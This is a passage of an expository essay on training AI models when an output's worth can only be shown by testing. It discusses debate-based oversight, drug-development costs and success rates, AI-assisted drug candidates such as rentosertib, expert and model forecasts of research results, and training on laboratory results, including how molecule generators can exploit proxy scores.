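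A critic can also mislead, and a judge who hears only one side may not notice. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models defend opposite answers before a judge, so that each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the paper's main experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier was 59.4 per cent accurate when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent accurate when they came from a debate between two programs, one honest and one lying.

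Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested natural-language debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without help, while AI judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information, as in mathematics problems.

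These models are now old, and stronger debaters could be better at exposing errors or at hiding them. The persuasion experiments in which AI systems out-argued champion debaters don't settle which effect would be larger, because those systems faced no rival trained to check their claims. In the story experiments, though, the debaters had a great advantage whatever their skill, because the answer was in the text and a quotation could prove it.

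### A molecule that meets every criterion

No text contains the answer for the drug molecule. Suppose chemists write a rubric for proposals, with a weight of 5 for a shape that should fit the known pocket in the protein, 3 for avoiding chemical groups known to be toxic, and 2 for a practical way to make the molecule. Two proposals meet all three criteria, so each earns a reward of 1.0. In the laboratory, one binds strongly and the other doesn't bind. Because their rewards are equal, training doesn't favor the one that works, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

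Adding the criterion "binds the protein strongly" to a rubric doesn't help by itself, because the judge would have to predict whether the molecule binds strongly. Grading against a reference answer, such as an existing drug, rewards resemblance to that drug. In a debate, both sides could cite the literature accurately and still leave the judge unable to tell which molecule binds, because nobody has measured the binding.

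These methods can help because many proposals fail for reasons that somebody could have found beforehand. A proposal usually comes with an argument, such as that a molecule will bind to a protein because its positive charge will meet a negative charge on the protein. A critic can break this argument into steps and check each one separately. Published structures may show that the negative charge lies buried where the molecule can't reach it, or simple chemistry may show that the molecule wouldn't carry a positive charge in the body. A chemist who would have accepted the argument may reject it once somebody points out the faulty step.

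This helps only to the extent that molecules with flawed arguments are less likely to bind. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed molecules would bind, and critics find a serious error in the arguments for 40 of them. If only one of those 40 would have bound, discarding them leaves 9 that bind among the other 60, which raises the success rate from 10 to 15 per cent before anyone runs a test. If four of the 40 would have bound, the remaining molecules have better arguments, but the success rate is still 10 per cent.

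Criteria, references and opponents can all help a judge recognise more, but each relies on what a person or model already knows or can work out. A judge cannot use them to rank the 60 molecules whose arguments contain no known error, unless the known facts also predict which ones bind.

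## Drug candidates, whose quality only tests can show

A molecule has to do more than bind its target protein to become a drug. The statement "this molecule is a good drug" combines at least six claims, and researchers test each in a different way.

| Claim | Test | Rough cost and time | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists can make it | Synthesise a sample | Thousands of dollars, days to weeks | Whether a factory could make it cheaply |
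| It binds its target | Assay with the purified protein | Up to hundreds of dollars, hours to days | Whether binding changes anything in a living cell |
| It spares other proteins | Assays with a panel of other proteins | Thousands of dollars, days to weeks | Effects on proteins outside the panel |
| It reaches the diseased tissue | Measure its concentration in dosed animals | Tens of thousands of dollars, weeks | Whether human bodies absorb it and break it down in the same way |
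| It is safe | Animal tests, then phase 1 trials | Phase 1: $7 million, 28 months | Rare harms and slow ones |
| It helps patients | Phase 2 and phase 3 trials | Phase 2: $21 million, 34 months. Phase 3: $89 million, 38 months | Effects over many years and in other kinds of patients |

Phase 1 trials usually give rising doses to a few healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test the drug on a small number of patients, and phase 3 trials on many more. The costs in the first four rows are only orders of magnitude, and a difficult molecule can cost far more. The trial figures are averages for 2000 to 2018 from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The phases overlap somewhat, so by the paper's figures the whole path from laboratory work to approval takes nearly ten years. Developing an approved drug costs $173 million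 on average, or $516 million including the cost of failures.

Each test covers only part of what matters. An assay puts the molecule in a well with one purified protein, but a patient has thousands of other proteins, a liver that breaks the molecule down, and a disease that may not depend much on the target. Animal tests fill some of this gap. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, of which about 20 per cent led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached such trials and had a known outcome, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the use tested in the animals, four more with caveats, and another 29 for some other use. Injuries may be an unusually hard field, but the result shows that success in rodents can guarantee little.

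Human trials can miss a drug's harms too. The average phase 1 trial enrols 51 people. If a drug harms one person in 100, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would harm none of 51 people taking it.

### How many candidates survive

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculates how often drugs passed each stage of development between 2014 and 2023. It covers 10,954 programmes tracked by the data company Citeline, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme.

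| Stage | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 that enter phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 |

Multiplying the four rates gives the chance that a programme entering phase 1 ends in approval:

$$0.473 \times 0.280 \times 0.550 \times 0.918 = 0.067$$

That is about one in 15. An earlier analysis for the industry association BIO put the figure at 7.9 per cent. It covered 9,704 programmes, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. Estimates from 2014 and 2016 were about 10 per cent.

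Part of the decline comes from companies stopping weak drugs sooner. In 2006–08 more than 75 per cent of programmes passed phase 1, but by 2021–23 fewer than 40 per cent did. Chancellor explains that companies increasingly enrol patients in phase 1 and look for early signs that the drug works. Stopping a drug at that stage avoids the expense of larger trials. Cancer drugs, which have only a 4.7 per cent chance of approval, also make up a growing share of programmes.

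The overall success rate depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn that analyses based on phase-to-phase rates can be biased. The drugs that passed phase 3 in a given decade are mostly not the ones that entered phase 1 in that decade, so multiplying the rates combines different groups of drugs. Success also looks rarer when analysts count programmes instead of drugs, because a drug that companies test in five diseases and sell for only one of them counts as one success and four failures.

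Sertkaya and colleagues give an overall success rate of 8.5 per cent, close to BIO's, but they count from the start of laboratory and animal work. From phase 1 onwards, their rates imply 12.5 per cent, nearly twice Citeline's figure. On all these estimates, most molecules that looked good enough to test in people did not become approved drugs.

### What a failure teaches

In these statistics, "failure" means only that a programme stopped, and Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading reason. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, reports that the biotech company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, while trimming its list of projects. In the phase 2 trial, lesions had shrunk in 50 per cent of patients on the high dose, compared with 28 per cent on placebo. Recursion's decision to drop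 the drug is therefore not evidence that the molecule doesn't work.

A trial that shows no benefit is also hard to interpret, because any of several claims could be false. For example, there might be a 50 per cent chance that blocking a drug's target would help against the disease, and a 70 per cent chance that enough of the drug reaches the tissue. If both are true, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If these chances are independent, the trial succeeds 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 28 per cent of the time, which happens to match the phase 2 rate above. If the trial fails, what researchers should conclude about the target depends on what else they measured.

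| What researchers know | Chance that the target was right |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | 50% |
| The trial failed | 31% |
| The trial failed, and enough of the drug reached the tissue | 17% |
| The trial failed, and too little of the drug reached the tissue | 50% |

In the last row, they have learned nothing about the target from the trial. Measuring the drug's concentration in the tissue can therefore be very useful, even though it can't change the trial's outcome.

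BenevolentAI tested BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema, on 91 adults for 28 days. The drug was safe but missed its goals for both itch and inflammation. IntuitionLabs presents this as a failure of the idea behind the target, which came from BenevolentAI's AI system, but the results would have been the same if too little of the drug had got through the skin. Schrödinger had a much clearer reason to stop developing its cancer drug SGR-2921, since two patients died from the treatment in phase 1. But those deaths don't show whether the drug would have worked at a safe dose.

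### Computed scores as proxies

Because real tests are slow, chemists use computed scores to choose which molecules to make. A docking program tries a molecule in many positions in the pocket of a three-dimensional protein model and adds up rough estimates of how strongly the two attract each other. To do this quickly, it usually treats the protein as nearly rigid and models the surrounding water only crudely. Other scores come from models trained on past assay results to predict a new molecule's activity from its structure. These predictions are most reliable for molecules similar to those already measured.

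Both scores are proxies, and even a good one makes many mistakes when real binders are rare. In a library of a million molecules, 100 might bind the target. If a docking program selects half of the binders and only 0.5 per cent of the other molecules, it will pick 50 binders and about 5,000 molecules that don't bind. Binders will be about 100 times as common in this selection as in a random one, but 99 per cent of the selected molecules still won't bind when a chemist tests them.

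The program in this example only sorts a fixed list, but a molecule generator proposes new structures and can search for ones that the score overrates. Most generators aren't chatbot-style language models. Some write molecules as strings of characters, predicting each next character, but they learn from lists of molecules rather than prose.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, showed how easy such scores are to exploit. They wrote a program that learns no chemistry and only inserts a single carbon atom into a known molecule. It scored about as well as much more sophisticated systems on common measures of whether generated molecules are valid, new and realistic.

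They also split assay data for several proteins in half and trained a predictor of activity on each half. Generators searched for molecules that the first predictor scored highly, while the second served as a control. If the molecules were improving, both scores should have risen together, but the first came to exceed the second. A similar gap opened between the scores of proxy and gold reward models when researchers over-optimised language models.

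Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed the explanation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, arguing that the fault lay in the predictors rather than the generators, because the two predictors already disagreed about ordinary molecules before any search began. With more suitable predictors, the generated molecules scored well on both. However, a drug project that pursues a new target has little data, so it may have to rely on the kind of predictor that caused the problem.

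A molecule can also score highly even if nobody can make it. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020), Wenhao Gao and Connor Coley used a synthesis-planning program to look for ways to make generated molecules from commercially available chemicals, and for many of the molecules it found none. Penalizing complicated structures helped, but it lowered the score that the generators were meant to raise.

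All three studies compared one computation with another, and nobody synthesised the molecules. They show that a score can rise without the molecules becoming more useful, but not how often this happens in company projects, where chemists discard bad proposals before making them.

### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Software helped to choose both the target protein and the molecule for rentosertib, which has gone further in development than most such drugs. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The two standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't cure the disease.

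The target came from PandaOmics, a program made by the biotech company Insilico Medicine. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, PandaOmics is partly based on transformers, the type of network behind language models. It combined biological data from patients' lungs with text such as scientific reports and trial results. In one search, it ranked the protein TNIK first. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but nobody had tested a drug against it for lung scarring.

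A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules had to form a hydrogen bond at a particular point in the protein's pocket, and the design included a water-repelling part to fill the pocket's deep end. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests took roughly 18 months. The drug then went through a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy people.

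Computed scores did not replace laboratory work. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project, over 12 to 18 months. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* attributes rentosertib's progress to combining structure prediction with experiments, for a target protein whose usual shape suited drug design.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial in patients, a small, early phase 2 trial (phase 2a) that ran from June 2023 to August 2024. Researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups.

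The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the figures for the top dose and the placebo.

| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

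The difference between the groups is 119 mL, with a rough interval of −10 to +245 mL if the two groups' intervals are treated as independent. The data are therefore consistent with a large benefit, a small one or, barely, none. Adjusting for differences between patients could narrow this range somewhat.

Individual readings were also noisy. Two patients' lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. One of them was in the placebo group, where a single error of that size shifts the average by 35 mL. Insilico Medicine also reports an analysis that excludes these two patients.

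The result is also less certain because some patients stopped early. According to IntuitionLabs, 12 of 18 patients (67 per cent) in the top-dose group completed treatment, compared with 15 of 17 (88 per cent) on placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking nintedanib. One analysis filled in the missing readings by assuming that patients who left would have fared like similar patients who stayed. If patients who were doing badly were more likely to leave, this assumption would exaggerate the benefit.

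About half the patients were taking one of the standard drugs. Among the rest, lung capacity rose by 187.8 mL at the top dose, but this subgroup was too small for a firm conclusion. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive and that the researchers called for longer and larger trials.

Insilico Medicine announced the start of a phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026. Later that month, the trial register listed it as not yet recruiting, with an estimated start date of 30 August. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients and compare rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks. If researchers split the patients evenly and readings vary as much as in the earlier trial, the uncertainty in the difference would shrink to about a third of what it was, or roughly 40 mL either way. That would easily distinguish a benefit of 119 mL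 from none. Treatment would run until the end of August 2027 even if every patient started on the planned first day, and enrolling the 71 patients for the earlier trial took up to nine months.

### Other AI-assisted drugs

"AI-designed" has no regulatory definition. It can mean that software proposed both the target and the molecule, as with rentosertib, or that it helped with one step of an ordinary project. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a vetted set of programmes at small companies. Most used AI to find a molecule, usually for a known target. Fewer used it to find the target, and some used it only to choose which disease or patients to treat.

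Whether zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, counts as AI-designed depends on what the label means. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls it AI-designed. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the drug with Schrödinger, whose software mostly uses physics to calculate how molecules bind, and then sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. Its target, TYK2, was already well known, and Sotyktu, the rival drug in the headline, acts on it too.

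Zasocitinib is also much further along in clinical testing than rentosertib. In two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 participants in total, around 70 per cent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. Takeda announced in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted its application for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. So whether an AI-designed drug has already succeeded in phase 3 depends on whether physics-based design counts as AI.

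Generate:Biomedicines began a phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI, in December 2025, so rentosertib was not the first to start phase 3 either. DSP-1181, often described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, began phase 1 in January 2020, but two years later its developer had abandoned it.

Haque and Sai-Palm surveyed the whole field in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. IntuitionLabs reports that they counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. By December 2025, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. Success rates can't be calculated from these counts, because many of the other drugs were still in trials and a drug can complete a phase without having worked.

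Success rates in phase 1 trials are encouraging. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in this phase. Roland gives a rate of 75 per cent for the most recent three years, well above the rate for similar small companies that didn't use AI. In phase 2, the 2024 study found a success rate of about 40 per cent, and Roland found no difference between companies that used AI and those that didn't.

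The samples are small. Four successes in ten phase 2 trials, for example, would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Companies that use AI may also differ from their peers in which targets they choose or how readily they stop a drug. But the pattern is plausible. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and software can learn from decades of measurements of these properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which nobody yet knows for a new target.

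Most of the systems behind these drugs are not language models, so their record is only indirect evidence about what models can learn from human text. They calculate from physical laws or learn from measurements of molecules, proteins and patients. PandaOmics is a partial exception because it also uses papers and trial reports. If the phase 3 trial succeeds, text will have helped to identify a useful target that nobody had tested for this disease. But the program's ranking combined text with data from patients' lungs, so the trial can't show how much the text contributed.

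## How well experts predict results before the test

Chemists, doctors and investors form opinions about a drug long before its trials end. The argument's third premise is that the worth of some outputs is neither known nor recognisable. For untested proposals, this is strictly true only if opinions like these are unrelated to the results.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Ideas about how to use language models can be tested in weeks, so researchers can compare opinions with results much sooner than with drugs. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas from an earlier study, some written by experts and some by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other experts had already scored each written idea from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea on a topic they knew, without revealing its source. The researchers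 each spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Four or five reviewers, who also didn't know the idea's source, then scored each paper.

| Measure | 19 human ideas, before → after | 24 model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 (−0.01) | 5.78 → 4.73 (−1.05) |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 (+0.08) | 5.65 → 3.90 (−1.76) |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 (−0.05) | 6.00 → 4.13 (−1.88) |
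| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 (−0.63) | 5.38 → 3.41 (−1.98) |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, having dropped significantly more than the human ideas on each. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. Their final lead is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but on none if each idea is counted once. The second method is safer because reviews of the same paper are not independent.

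The researchers' changes to the model's ideas probably don't explain why the scores for those ideas dropped. Si and colleagues allowed changes to the experiments but not to the proposed method, and they checked every change. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and model ideas 3.1. Reviewers found the two groups of papers about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10). For six of the model's ideas, the researchers replaced a costly evaluation by people with an automatic one, but leaving out those six made little difference to the results. The researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours against 113 for human ideas, which may have contributed to the drop.

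The reviewers' comments suggest another explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict, but that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Scores given to ideas on paper poorly predicted which ideas would do well later. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For effectiveness scores, it was 0.02 and 0.17. These estimates are rough. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The later scores are also partly opinion, and noise in them would make any real relationship look weaker.

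Before the experiments, reviewers rated the model's ideas 1.2 points higher for effectiveness than the human ideas, but afterwards they rated them 0.7 points lower. A reward based on the first scores would have trained a policy to produce ideas like the model's, which were probably no better than the human ones and may have been worse.

In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of texts. Each pair contained the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, since nobody tested them.

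### Chemists choosing molecules

In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to pick which of about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs, were worth developing. At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8 per cent of the fragments, and most of those were rejections. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), two chemists' choices had an average similarity of 0.28. When chemists reviewed the same fragments again, their new choices had a similarity of 0.52 to their own earlier ones.

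The chemists said they considered about eight properties on average, but one or two were usually enough to predict their choices. The best predictor of one chemist's choices was fragment size, which that chemist had not mentioned.

Simple comparisons gave more consistent results. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis pairs of molecules and asked which they would take further. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In two preliminary rounds, kappa was 0.40 and 0.32 between chemists, and about 0.6 between a chemist's first and second answers to the same question. If both options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.4 means that two chemists agree 70 per cent of the time, close to the figure for InstructGPT's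 labellers.

Choung and colleagues then trained a neural network on more than 5,000 comparisons, much as developers train a reward model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions of new choices scored about 0.74 and were still improving as more data came in.

Neither study compared the chemists' choices with laboratory results. The Novartis question didn't name a target protein, so no binding test could have shown a choice to be wrong. The network's scores separated approved drugs from molecules listed systematically by a computer, although Choung and colleagues say that differences in size may partly explain this. The chemists could therefore recognise what drugs tend to look like, but not necessarily which new molecules would work.

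Experts may show more knowledge when they are asked more specific questions. In an exercise at the drug company Sanofi, 92 researchers tried to improve promising molecules, and their combined decisions were significantly better than individual decisions for properties such as absorption and toxicity.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Expert Human Feedback to Advance Pharmaceutical Generative AI* (2023), Insilico Medicine invited chemists to give a thumbs up or down to molecules from Chemistry42, the program that helped design rentosertib. The company planned to use these ratings to improve the program's reward functions. The company also conceded that experts are often wrong and that many properties can't be predicted without an experiment.

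### Doctors forecasting trials

A clinical trial either meets its main goal or misses it, so researchers can score forecasts directly. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists for the probability that each of five ongoing trials in their own field would succeed. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forty per cent of the trials succeeded, so always answering 40 per cent would have scored 0.24.

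Two members of that team also worked on *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues), which concludes from earlier research that experts seem unable to predict which treatments will succeed.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators to forecast the outcomes of their own trials. For the 104 trials with known results, investigators gave an average 60 per cent chance of success, but only 43 per cent succeeded. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always answering 50 per cent.

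Yet the forecasts did contain information. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 76 per cent of the time (uncertainty range 65 to 85 per cent). The two results are compatible because the Brier score gets worse when forecasts are too optimistic, while the second measure depends only on their order. An investigator who gave 90 per cent to every trial that succeeded and 80 per cent to every trial that failed would rank every success above every failure but have a Brier score of about 0.37. In training, GRPO would cancel out any optimism that raised every score equally.

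These investigators knew their own trials well, and only 17 per cent of those invited took part. The trials also ranged from drugs to behavioural treatments, so the ranking may partly reflect obvious differences between types of trial.

Forecasts of trials can also make experts look less knowledgeable than they are, because someone has already rejected the least promising treatments. Suppose 10 of 1,000 molecules would work, and experts discard 900 but lose only one that works. Nine of the remaining 100 would then work, so the success rate rises from 1 to 9 per cent. If the experts used everything they knew to make this selection, their forecasts of which of the remaining 100 will work will be no better than chance.

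### Models that forecast results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do better than experts. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and recorded which idea in each pair had done better on most benchmarks. GPT-4.1 initially picked the better idea about half the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. Every test pair included at least one idea that had appeared after the model's training data ended.

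For 45 difficult pairs of ideas, the researchers also asked 25 experts, five for each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the model on 29 (64.4 per cent), though luck could account for much of the gap. However, the test was stricter for the model, which had to give the same answer with the two ideas in either order. The experts often chose the more mathematically complicated idea when it was the weaker one, an error the model made much less often.

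The 77 per cent figure could be too high, because the pairs came from published papers, whose authors usually report that their own method won. Wen, Si and colleagues found that the model's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, although the model slightly favoured longer descriptions. Its accuracy was 63.6 per cent on a small set of unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, and this figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy on new proposals.

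In neuroscience, language models also beat human experts at picking out real results on the BrainBench test (Luo and colleagues, 2024). *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards raised its accuracy from 20 to 77 per cent. Guessing between two options would normally be right half the time, so the low starting figure probably means that many of the model's answers before training were inconsistent or unusable.

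These results support the earlier suggestion that text can contain patterns no reader has noticed. But GPT-4.1, whose training data already included a great deal of AI research, did no better than chance until it was also trained on the outcomes of experiments. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not improve its results. The improvement came from published measurements, which don't yet exist for a new kind of molecule.

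### What a weak forecast is worth

Even a poor forecast can save laboratory work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 molecules bind a protein, and a company can afford to test 100. If forecasts and true binding strengths both follow normal distributions with correlation $r$, the chance that the forecaster puts a random pair in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The company tests the 100 molecules with the highest forecasts.

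| Pairs in the right order | Correlation $r$ | Binders among the 100 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 15 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 28 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 51 |

The last two rows use the trained model's accuracy on research ideas, and forecasts about molecules may well be less accurate. But even the forecaster in the second row, who is right on 55 per cent of pairs, finds 1.5 times as many binders as random choice would.

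The same forecast is much less reliable as a reward. The highest of 1,000 forecasts is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.16, the molecule with that forecast has an expected binding strength only about 0.5 standard deviations above average (0.16 × 3.2). Most of its high score therefore comes from the forecaster's error. A laboratory finds the error when it tests the molecule, but a policy trained only on the forecast never gets that correction.

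Choung and colleagues saw this when they used their network's scores to steer a molecule generator. They found it useful to limit or stop the search once scores approached the most extreme values in the training data, because otherwise the generator produced odd and even invalid molecules. They attribute this to over-optimising the scores on kinds of molecules the network had never seen.

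## Using laboratory results as the training signal

A policy trained on forecasts can exploit their errors, and finding those errors requires making and testing some of the molecules. *Information-Dense Synthesis for Molecular Discovery* (2026) describes the usual way of doing this as a four-step loop.

1. Design a molecule, $x$.
2. Make it in the laboratory.
3. Run an assay, which returns $y$, a noisy measurement of the molecule's true activity $f(x)$.
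4. Use the result to update an estimate of $f$, and go back to the first step.

Nobody in this loop has to recognise a good molecule before it is tested, but some of the candidates have to work at least a little. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 candidates is active and nobody knows which. Any method of choosing will average about 5,000 failures before finding it, because each failure rules out only the molecule tested. At one 384-well plate a day, that takes 13 days, and with a million candidates it would take about three and a half years. The paper's remedy is to get more information from each synthesis. For example, if chemists could test half of the remaining candidates in one mixture, each clear result would rule out half of them, and 14 tests would be enough to find the active molecule among 10,000.

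Most searches are less extreme. Molecules that resemble an active one are often weakly active themselves, and these weak results can guide the next design.

### Three uses of a result

The update in the last step can take several forms. Suppose a model proposes four molecules, and an assay measures their binding strengths as 2, 5, 5 and 8 on some scale.

| Use | What happens to the four results | What changes |
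|---|---|---|
| In the context | The model reads them before it proposes the next four molecules | Only the prompt |
| To build a predictor | A second model uses them to score thousands of untested molecules | The predictor, and also the policy if the scores serve as rewards |
| As a direct reward | Group-relative optimisation gives the four molecules advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 | The policy's parameters |

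A laboratory result in the model's context can guide the rest of a project, but it doesn't train the model, so it has no effect on the next project unless somebody supplies it again. The advantage is that the model can act on one surprising measurement immediately, whereas training on a single reward barely changes the parameters.

### Replayed experiments

Replaying past experiments avoids the wait for laboratory results. Researchers store the results of these experiments, and when a model chooses an experiment from this set, a program looks up its result.

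In *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy directly with replayed results from 3,955 measured runs of a reaction that joins nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. The runs combined 15 starting materials, four ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 22 additives and three bases. The policy was a very small neural network, not a language model, and it picked a ligand, an additive and a base for each starting material.

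The network first learned to imitate a narrow set of examples, in which each starting material appeared with only one of the four ligands. The researchers assigned these ligands without looking at the yields, so the restriction worked like an arbitrary laboratory habit. They then asked the network for reactions with a 90 per cent yield and rewarded it for getting close, using 2,000 lookups.

| Policy | Average distance from the requested yield | Choices of a ligand missing from the examples |
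|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50 points | 29% |
| After training on measured yields | 30 points | 70% |
| Random choice | 57 points | 75% |
| Best measured reaction every time | 21 points | – |

Random choice departs from the examples even more often and does worse, so the policy must have learned which of the ligands missing from the examples were useful. Training on measured yields corrected a limitation that the network had picked up by imitation. But the researchers trained and scored the policy on the same 15 starting materials, so the experiment doesn't show whether it learned anything about reactions outside the catalogue.

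The researchers got a similar result with a small language model that laid out fuel for a nuclear reactor, although a physics simulation supplied the reward. All 10,000 example layouts had 16 neutron-absorbing rods, while the best layouts after training had between 28 and 35. Random search found equally good designs once they restricted it to layouts with 20 to 40 rods, so one short rule about the number of rods would capture much of what the model had learned.

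*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded results from 1,389 CRISPR screens to replay rounds of experiments. CRISPR screens alter the activity of many genes and record which ones affect some trait of the cell, such as its survival. In the replay, a policy picks 100 genes a round for ten rounds and learns after each round which of them affected the trait (the hits). The team trained a network called AssayFormer on 1,349 of the screens. In the last stage of training, it earned reward only for hits beyond those that a version without access to earlier results would have found. This rewarded the network for using earlier results, which simply counting hits does not do. The team also trained a language model with 27 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on replayed screens, so laboratory measurements can also serve directly as the reward for a language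 model.

On 20 newer screens, their best system found 27.7 per cent of the hits after testing about 5 per cent of the genes, which is 5.67 times as many as random choice would have found.

The biotech company Leash Biosciences offers replay on a larger scale. Pennic (2026), in *Leash Biosciences Raises $11M to Expand Automated Lab for AI Drug Discovery*, reports that the company has tested 6.3 million molecules against nearly 1,000 proteins. In October 2026 it launched Minos, a set of virtual laboratories in which AI agents choose experiments and receive the stored measurements in their context. Agents ran about 100,000 campaigns there in the first six weeks. Leash says it will publish evidence that training in Minos substantially improves models, but it has not yet done so, and it made the promise while announcing a funding round.

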